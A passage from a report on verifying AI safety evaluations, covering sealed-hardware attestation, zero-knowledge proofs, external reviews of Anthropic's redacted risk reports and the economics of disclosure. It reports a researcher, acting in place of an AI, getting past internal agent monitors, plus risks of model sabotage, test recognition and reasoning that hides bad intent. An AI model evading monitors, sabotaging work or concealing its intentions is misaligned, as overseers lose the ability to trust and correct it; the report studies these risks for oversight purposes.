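3. The developer encrypts the model with a key that only the environment can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test.
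4. The environment decrypts both and runs the test in an inner compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that contains the result and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program. The environment publishes the statement in a public log.
6. Later, the developer loads the model into a new sealed environment to serve users. This environment takes the model's fingerprint and shuts down if it doesn't match the log. With each reply, the user receives a signed statement that links the prompt and the reply to the model and its test result.

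Without step 6, a developer could pass the test with one model and sell another. A user can also keep the signed replies and show them to a regulator if a model that passed the test behaves badly. But the developer also has to serve its customers from sealed hardware, a much bigger commitment than using it for a single test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they ran the tests on a similar processor without the seal and on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Speed and cost are per token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes.

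| | Sealed processor | Unsealed processor | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The seal accounts for little of the difference in speed. The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. It was less accurate mainly because the researchers had to round the model's weights to fit them into memory, and they also gave the model less room for text. The seal roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that figure matches their unsealed run. At the prices in the table, the sealed run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

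Rounding the weights also weakens the result. The protocol can prove that a developer made the rounded model from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues would let the developer test the rounded model and offer users the full one. But the two models differed by several points on MMLU, and they could differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Users therefore have reason to look for a test of the model that answers them.

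### Sealed GPUs and a test of a commercial model

Newer hardware has removed most of the speed problem. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that sealing a GPU reduced its throughput under load by 11.5% to 20.2%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. These losses are far smaller than the prototype's hundredfold slowdown. The largest models need several GPUs, and the H100 could not extend the seal across them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's next generation also encrypts the links between GPUs.

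In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe was the first such test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's private questions. The test ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI verification, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. A 2024 trial with the British institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

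The main difficulty was that the programs were secret too. A developer's code for running a model may contain trade secrets, but an evaluator needs to read it to be sure it won't leak the test questions. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

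Google did not manage this for Gemini, because rewriting the model's code to use only public functions would have taken too much work. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect everything. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that a seal protects users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI was relying heavily on the company that the seal was supposed to keep out.

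The pilot is good evidence that a commercial model can run this way, but weaker evidence that Google could not have seen the prompts. The public also learned little about Gemini's safety, because the paper describes the set-up but not the score. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

Sealed hardware can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks, including one that gives a processor false information about where its memory is. An attestation identifies the software version, so users can refuse versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws that nobody has reported. Running the test on two manufacturers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give a thief two chances to steal the model or the questions.

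### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He shows them to a friend, hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who sees the colours can always tell whether he swapped them, while someone guessing would have only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which is red.

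To keep the model secret in an AI test, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model on the questions, and proves that the committed weights produced its answers. Each answer takes billions of additions and multiplications, which the proof system turns into equations. It then combines the equations using random numbers that the developer can't choose. If the developer has falsified even one step, the combined equation will almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

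A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the evaluator, but the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. An evaluator who wants to reuse the questions therefore still needs sealed hardware.

### Cheaper proofs and what they give up

These proofs used to be far too slow for a large test. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights in tests by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026). Several systems from 2026 are much faster, but each involves a tradeoff.

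*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test with 2,400 prompts of this length would cost about $154 and take one GPU nearly 62 hours. A developer could easily afford this for a simple question set, but tests in which a model works as an agent can involve far more text than the longest proof in *Sable*, which covered 16,384 tokens.

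Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the whole model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results vary a little from one machine to another, so Solberg had to convert the model to whole numbers. The converted model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A proof about the converted model is therefore little evidence about the model people use, unless the developer also serves the converted version to users.

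Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion weights. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. The system also can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short, so in a safety test a developer could remove the dangerous end of an answer and still have a valid proof.

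FlashProve and Sable both require a converted model, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from models as companies normally run them. This work is at an early stage. One proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of the argument that the method keeps the model secret is unfinished.

Anchuri and colleagues save much more time by checking only a small part of the calculation. The developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate value in the run. The evaluator then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, with one value in each layer. For each value on the path, the developer reveals the numbers that went into it, and the evaluator recalculates it. Committing to a run of Llama 2 took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof.

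This kind of spot check reveals some of the weights and can miss a small change. If a developer alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it, so the evaluator would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues describe protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Their experiments are more encouraging about detecting a developer that runs a different model altogether. The chat version of Llama 2 and the version it was trained from produced measurably different values on every path tested, and none of the researchers' attempts to forge matching values worked.

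Spot checks are therefore better suited to step 6 of the Attestable Audits protocol than to the test itself. A company that secretly switched its customers to a cheaper model would have to avoid detection on every query. If each check had only a 1% chance of catching the switch, 300 checks would together have a 95% chance. In a safety test, however, a developer may need to change only a few answers, which spot checks could miss.

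| | Sealed hardware | Full proof | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the model from the evaluator | Yes | Only if zero-knowledge | Partly |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes | No | No |
| What the reader has to trust | The chip's manufacturer and usually the cloud company | The mathematics and the proof software | That cheating would affect many paths |
| Extra computing | Up to about 20% on a GPU | 41 to 50 times the original run for Sable | Milliseconds |

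Sealed hardware is the only one of these methods that protects a private test, so it is the best choice for most safety evaluations today. Full proofs are better when the questions can be public or the evaluator will use them only once, and when readers don't trust the hardware.

### Purpose-built verification hardware

Today's sealed chips protect commercial data, and their designers didn't have to convince rival governments to trust them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would monitor everything going in or out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the keys it uses to sign its statements. The design would be public so that anyone could look for flaws.

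The second processor would keep signed records of the chip's work. Like existing hardware, it could run a private test on a private model. It could also show that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. If the records accounted for a data centre's full capacity, they could show that the developer had not trained an undeclared model there. That would help inspectors check that a declaration is complete, but only for chips that have the second processor.

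Much of this is still a plan. In April 2025, the designers expected that strong physical protection and good verification methods could take several years to develop. They suggested starting with the security features of existing chips and adding seals and cameras.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that governments could adopt a commercial design as is. Chip companies rush products to market, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. A government might also suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed.

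Inspectors would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. This would be much better at detecting large-scale cheating than at preventing the theft of a model. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a thief who wants to copy a powerful model may need to tamper with only one device, and the chance of catching it would be 0.1%.

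A company and an auditor in the same country need much less protection than this. They can sue each other, and neither is likely to take a chip apart under a microscope. Commercial sealed hardware is probably good enough for most of their tests, as long as the company doesn't also control the attestation.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model and got a particular score. A zero-knowledge proof can show the same thing if it covers the grading as well as the model's answers. This rules out several kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a score or testing a different model, but the score can still be misleading.

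A signed result can still be misleading if the test or the marking program is faulty. If FrontierMath's original problems had been run on sealed hardware, the chip would have signed the scores despite the faulty problems. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the marking program could not read some of the model's answers. The signed result would have been 51.4%, but the model's accuracy was 57.4% when those answers were excluded.

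An attested evaluation may still do a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities. The attestation fixes the prompts, tools and number of attempts so that nobody can misreport them later, but it is equally valid whether the testing was careless or thorough. Readers still need a description of the method or a reviewer who has read the program. Sealed hardware makes it easier to get a second opinion, since another evaluator can bring better prompts without the developer releasing the model.

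A developer can also run many tests and publish the best result. In Trask and colleagues' system, the two parties decide who receives the result, and whoever set up the environment can switch it off. A public log prevents selective reporting only if it records every test before anyone knows its score.

Finally, the score may not hold on other questions. In July 2026, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certified model can have over 99% accuracy on an audit set its developer already knows and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

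### Fixing the model before drawing the questions

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the evaluator draws the test questions. The evaluator draws them at random, independently of the model and its training data, and the developer then proves how the committed model did on them. Because the developer can't change the model after seeing the questions, it can't prepare the model for them.

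Luck and colleagues also calculate how many questions this takes. Suppose an evaluator wants a model to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The error rate on a random sample will differ a little from the true rate, so the evaluator allows a margin *δ* and passes any model with a test error rate of up to 5% + *δ*. With *n* questions, the chance of failing a model that meets the 5% limit is at most 2e^(−2*nδ*²). The same bound applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 5% + 2*δ*.

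With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 points, both chances are below 1 in 1,000. The evaluator would pass a model that got up to 7% of the test questions wrong, and could be confident that its true error rate was at most 9%. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many questions.

Few safety tests have 10,000 questions, and a margin of 2 points would be useless for a danger that should almost never occur. In these cases, an evaluator can pass only models that give no dangerous answers, and calculate an upper bound as in the earlier Frontier-7B example.

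The questions must also stay independent of the next model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test sets or reuses questions that the developer has largely learned. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer sees every question, so the evaluator needs a new set each time. With sealed hardware, the evaluator can keep a large private pool and draw a new random sample from it for each model. If the developer changes the model after the test, the evaluator should draw another sample.

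## Having outsiders review what the public cannot see

Sealed hardware can sign a test score, but people still have to judge whether the test was good and whether the developer's conclusion follows from the score. Much of what they need to read is confidential. When an outside reviewer reads it and publishes only a conclusion, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer saw, how long the review lasted, how independent the reviewer was, and who controlled the published text.

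### Access and time

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat access to the model, information about it and the time available separately, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and very little of another.

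An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes also the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. An evaluator with white-box access can study all of the model's internal activity and train the model further.

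Seeing a model's output probabilities can, by itself, save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question it should always answer "no". An evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of getting at least one "yes". An evaluator who sees the probabilities could read that chance directly after asking once. The advantage is smaller for long answers because a model can word them in many ways.

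Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, a release that depends on the results, or a test with tools that protect the developer's secrets |

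They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the EU code, whose names are confusing. "Best practice" is the lowest, "the state of the art" is in the middle, and "more innovative" processes are the highest.

Review periods vary from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and some evaluators get no access before a release. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to adapt them to a new model or find out whether a low score came from a fault in the test.

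In September 2026, METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.1 after 10 business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. More days with the model would not have made Anthropic's information easier to verify.

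### Levels of assurance

In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a review can support. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the whole company as well as the model.

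AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. No review can do that today, so readers of even the best one have to trust the company on some things the reviewer couldn't check.

A review at any level goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when any assumption stops being true.

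### Limited reviews and deeper ones

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting a review and fitting it to the release. Charnock and colleagues list several risks of deeper access. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, or misuse a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Developers also need staff to supervise the work, and a long review can delay a release. For a small update to a model that outsiders have already tested, these drawbacks may well outweigh the benefits.

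Deeper access can help reviewers find dangerous abilities that a shallow review would miss. If a company relies on a shallow review to release a model, any mistake affects everyone else. Evaluators with more time and context are also less likely to exaggerate a danger. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks of deeper access with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a reviewer opens, and secure rooms for reading documents. But they conclude only that the benefits "might" outweigh the drawbacks, and they don't measure either.

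Two exercises from 2026 provide some evidence in favour of giving outside reviewers deeper access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, got past existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. In October, one employee each from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar three-week exercise.

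A reviewer who had only read a description of these systems would probably have missed some of the weaknesses, so the exercises are a good argument for giving reviewers deep access, though not for publishing everything they find, because the details would also help an attacker.

A sensible compromise is to match the depth of a review to the model, using a rule that the developer publishes in advance. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a deeper review by calling a shallow one "proportionate".

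### Independence and the right to publish

A reviewer who depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or review AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from wider auditing, although the proposals would also restrict those organisations.

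METR did not charge Anthropic for its assessments in September and November 2026. In the six months to August, it raised about $71 million in commitments. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens for using their models. A developer can stop providing these, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

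Control over publication can matter more than money. Suppose a developer with an unsafe model quietly commissions four reviews, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If all four must publish, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will report the problem. If the developer can block any review it dislikes, there is a 59% chance that it will have at least one favourable review to show the public. Reviewers can prevent this by announcing every review and its terms when the review begins.

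Developers also need to know that a reviewer can keep secrets. A reviewer that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

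### The first sabotage review

METR published its first full review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work began on August 20, when Anthropic shared a draft with its planned redactions. METR also saw the full text, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

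Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered four questions:

1. What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Were its stated reasons sound?
3. Did the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of them bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of training, the filtering of training data, differences between generations of models, and the status of internal research. Anthropic made them to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. METR agreed that the material fitted those reasons and thought the balance was reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which the public could learn only from someone who had seen both the redacted and unredacted texts.

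Only one group of redactions affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed the information it used to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was close to Opus 4. METR asked for a summary, and the final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods, but did not include the figure. Readers could at least see that this step of the argument relied on an unpublished number, which METR could not directly verify.

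The review also corrected a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Such penalties could make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the finished report might never have learned this.

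METR found 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft, and 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the last version it saw. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. One remaining doubt was whether Opus 4 had recognised Anthropic's tests more often than the company thought, though METR considered this less worrying because the model's abilities were so limited.

Much of the review still depended on Anthropic's honesty. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time of publication, and that interview gave no sign of a substantial inconsistency.

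One interview is weak evidence. If one in ten employees knew of a false answer and would admit it, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and interviewing fifteen would have a 79% chance. But Anthropic had asked for volunteers, who may differ from other staff. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

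### Missing evidence without redactions

In March 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It published separate reviews of Anthropic's February 11 and March 3 texts and explained how the reviews differed, so readers could see how its assessment had changed, which they usually can't do when a reviewer publishes only a final version.

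METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that it is generally difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

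This time Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including the staff survey, internal tests of research ability, and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic published only summaries of the results, and METR (2026) did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

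A report can have no redactions and still hide most of its evidence by summarizing it. In some ways this is worse for the reader than a redaction, because nothing on the page shows that evidence is missing. A developer that wanted to avoid criticism of its redactions could write summaries instead.

### The four-company report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, and considered what agents could do, why they might do it, and whether they would have the opportunity. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and examine non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of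 AI.

In most of its earlier work for Anthropic, METR commented on the company's own argument. This time it made its own assessment, so the companies had less influence over which risks it considered.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own announcement. This is a good rule because it lets a company keep a technical detail secret without letting it soften METR's conclusion.

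The rule would let a company approve the reassuring facts and refuse the worrying ones. To address this, METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, no company had held back further information that was important to METR's conclusions. If a company had done so, METR would have had to point out the gap or make a false statement.

Including four companies on the same terms also meant that no developer bore the risks of openness alone. But all four volunteered for the pilot, so it can't show what a less willing company would have allowed.

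### The autumn 2026 reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The public version refers to one of its main models only as "Model 2". Outsiders can't run their own tests on a model they can't identify, so they depend more than usual on reviewers.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They called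 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also reported that they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. This is among the most useful things a reviewer can disclose, because readers who still don't know what the examples were can tell that they should rely less on the monitoring. If the reviewers had said only that the redactions were "material", readers would not have known which way to adjust.

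On November 5, METR published two more documents based on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, and saw forecasts for a future model.

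METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's conclusions with the private version of the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was consistent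 with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up their own work.

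The terms of METR's reviews varied a good deal:

| Review | The developer's power over METR's text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Each company approved the release of its own evidence but could not edit the report | METR marked any place where missing evidence was important |
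| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or block it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Pace of research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

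The formal limits on Anthropic's power to veto what METR published were weakest in September and October. Yet Anthropic let METR publish the criticism of its monitoring in October, which is some evidence that it was not using the veto to protect its image. In November, Anthropic removed far more, but METR had an agreed right to tell readers about the removals and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. A reviewer should ask for these rights in every contract, because readers can't count on a company to use a veto with restraint.

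### How to judge a redacted report

A reader without access to the private evidence can still judge how far to trust a redacted report:

1. List what the developer removed, by subject. Include evidence that the report relies on but only summarises, as well as visible redactions.
2. Compare each removal with the reason given for it. A reason that fits a training method may not fit the size of a survey sample.
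3. Find out who checked the reason, what that person saw, and whether the developer could change or block the findings.
4. Set aside every step of the argument that depends on the missing material, and see what the rest supports.

METR's November assessment is a good test of this procedure. It does well on the first step because METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important redactions where they occurred. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the obstacles that could stop progress from accelerating further.

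Anthropic's reason for redacting this kind of material is plausible. Details of how the company trains models faster could help its competitors do the same, so people who worry about the pace of AI have a reason to want them kept secret. But the same details would help the public judge how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping them private, and it made the redactions itself. Readers can't check whether its reason applies to every passage it removed.

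The third step gives mixed results. METR saw the missing evidence, took no payment and had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers have good reason to trust its description of them. But METR is only one reviewer, and it worked with data Anthropic supplied.

The last step shows how much the conclusion depends on that trust. METR's main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny reports the estimates as follows:

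| Calculation | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

All these figures are above 1, so the claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up is fairly well supported even without the redacted evidence, though the claim that it has doubled is less secure. METR thought the lower figure of 1.4 might reflect an index that understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

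Two other conclusions require readers to trust METR more. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, it also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Because the analysis is redacted, readers can treat this second conclusion as a well-informed reviewer's opinion, but can't check the reasoning.

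Guessing what the missing evidence contains is also risky. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the private case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Unlike with the October review of monitoring, readers can't tell from this statement which way to adjust their conclusions.

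If a conclusion does not hold up at the fourth step, the developer should offer a substitute for the missing evidence, as a host must under managed access. It could publish a range instead of an exact figure, let the reviewer state which way the evidence points, or show the material to a second reviewer. Some readers with a right to confidential information could see everything. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for the full November assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

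## Predicting how people will read missing results

Most readers of a safety report see neither the private evidence nor a reviewer's account of it. If they notice that a result is missing, they have to guess what it was. Economists worked out around 1980 how a careful reader should guess. Later experiments found that people often guess too favourably, although a visible gap can also make them doubt an accurate report.

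### Unravelling, with scores from 1 to 5

Suppose developers' models score from 1 to 5 on a safety test, where 5 is the safest and each score is equally common. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. If a developer stays silent, readers guess its model's score, and the developer wants that guess to be as high as possible.

If all the developers stayed silent, readers would guess the average, which is 3. But some developers would then have a reason to speak:

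1. A developer with a 4 or a 5 does better by publishing, because readers would otherwise take it for a 3.
2. Readers now know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, so they guess 2.
3. A developer with a 3 therefore publishes too. Only 1 and 2 remain, and readers guess 1.5.
4. A developer with a 2 publishes, and readers correctly guess that anyone still silent has a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, no law would have to force developers to publish, because readers would treat silence as the worst result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out that the argument rests on strong assumptions. In the case of a safety test, they are roughly these:

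- The developer has a result, and readers know it does.
- Readers can check a published result.
- Publishing costs little or nothing.
- Readers know which results the developer would like them to believe it has.
- Readers work out what silence means, and developers expect them to.

AI evaluations break all of these to some extent. Readers often can't check a score, and publishing one may help attackers or competitors. It also isn't always clear which results a developer wants people to believe. A high score on a test of hacking ability alarms regulators but may attract customers and investors. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* describes uncertainty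 about what the audience wants as an exception to unravelling, because a company that doesn't know how people will take a result may prefer to say nothing.

A silent developer may also have nothing to publish. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) shows that if investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news, only some managers disclose. A company with a poor result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. A company can also skip the test so that nobody can ask for the result. Requiring developers to run a test and declare that they ran it removes this excuse, even if the score stays private.

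### Adding a legitimate reason for silence

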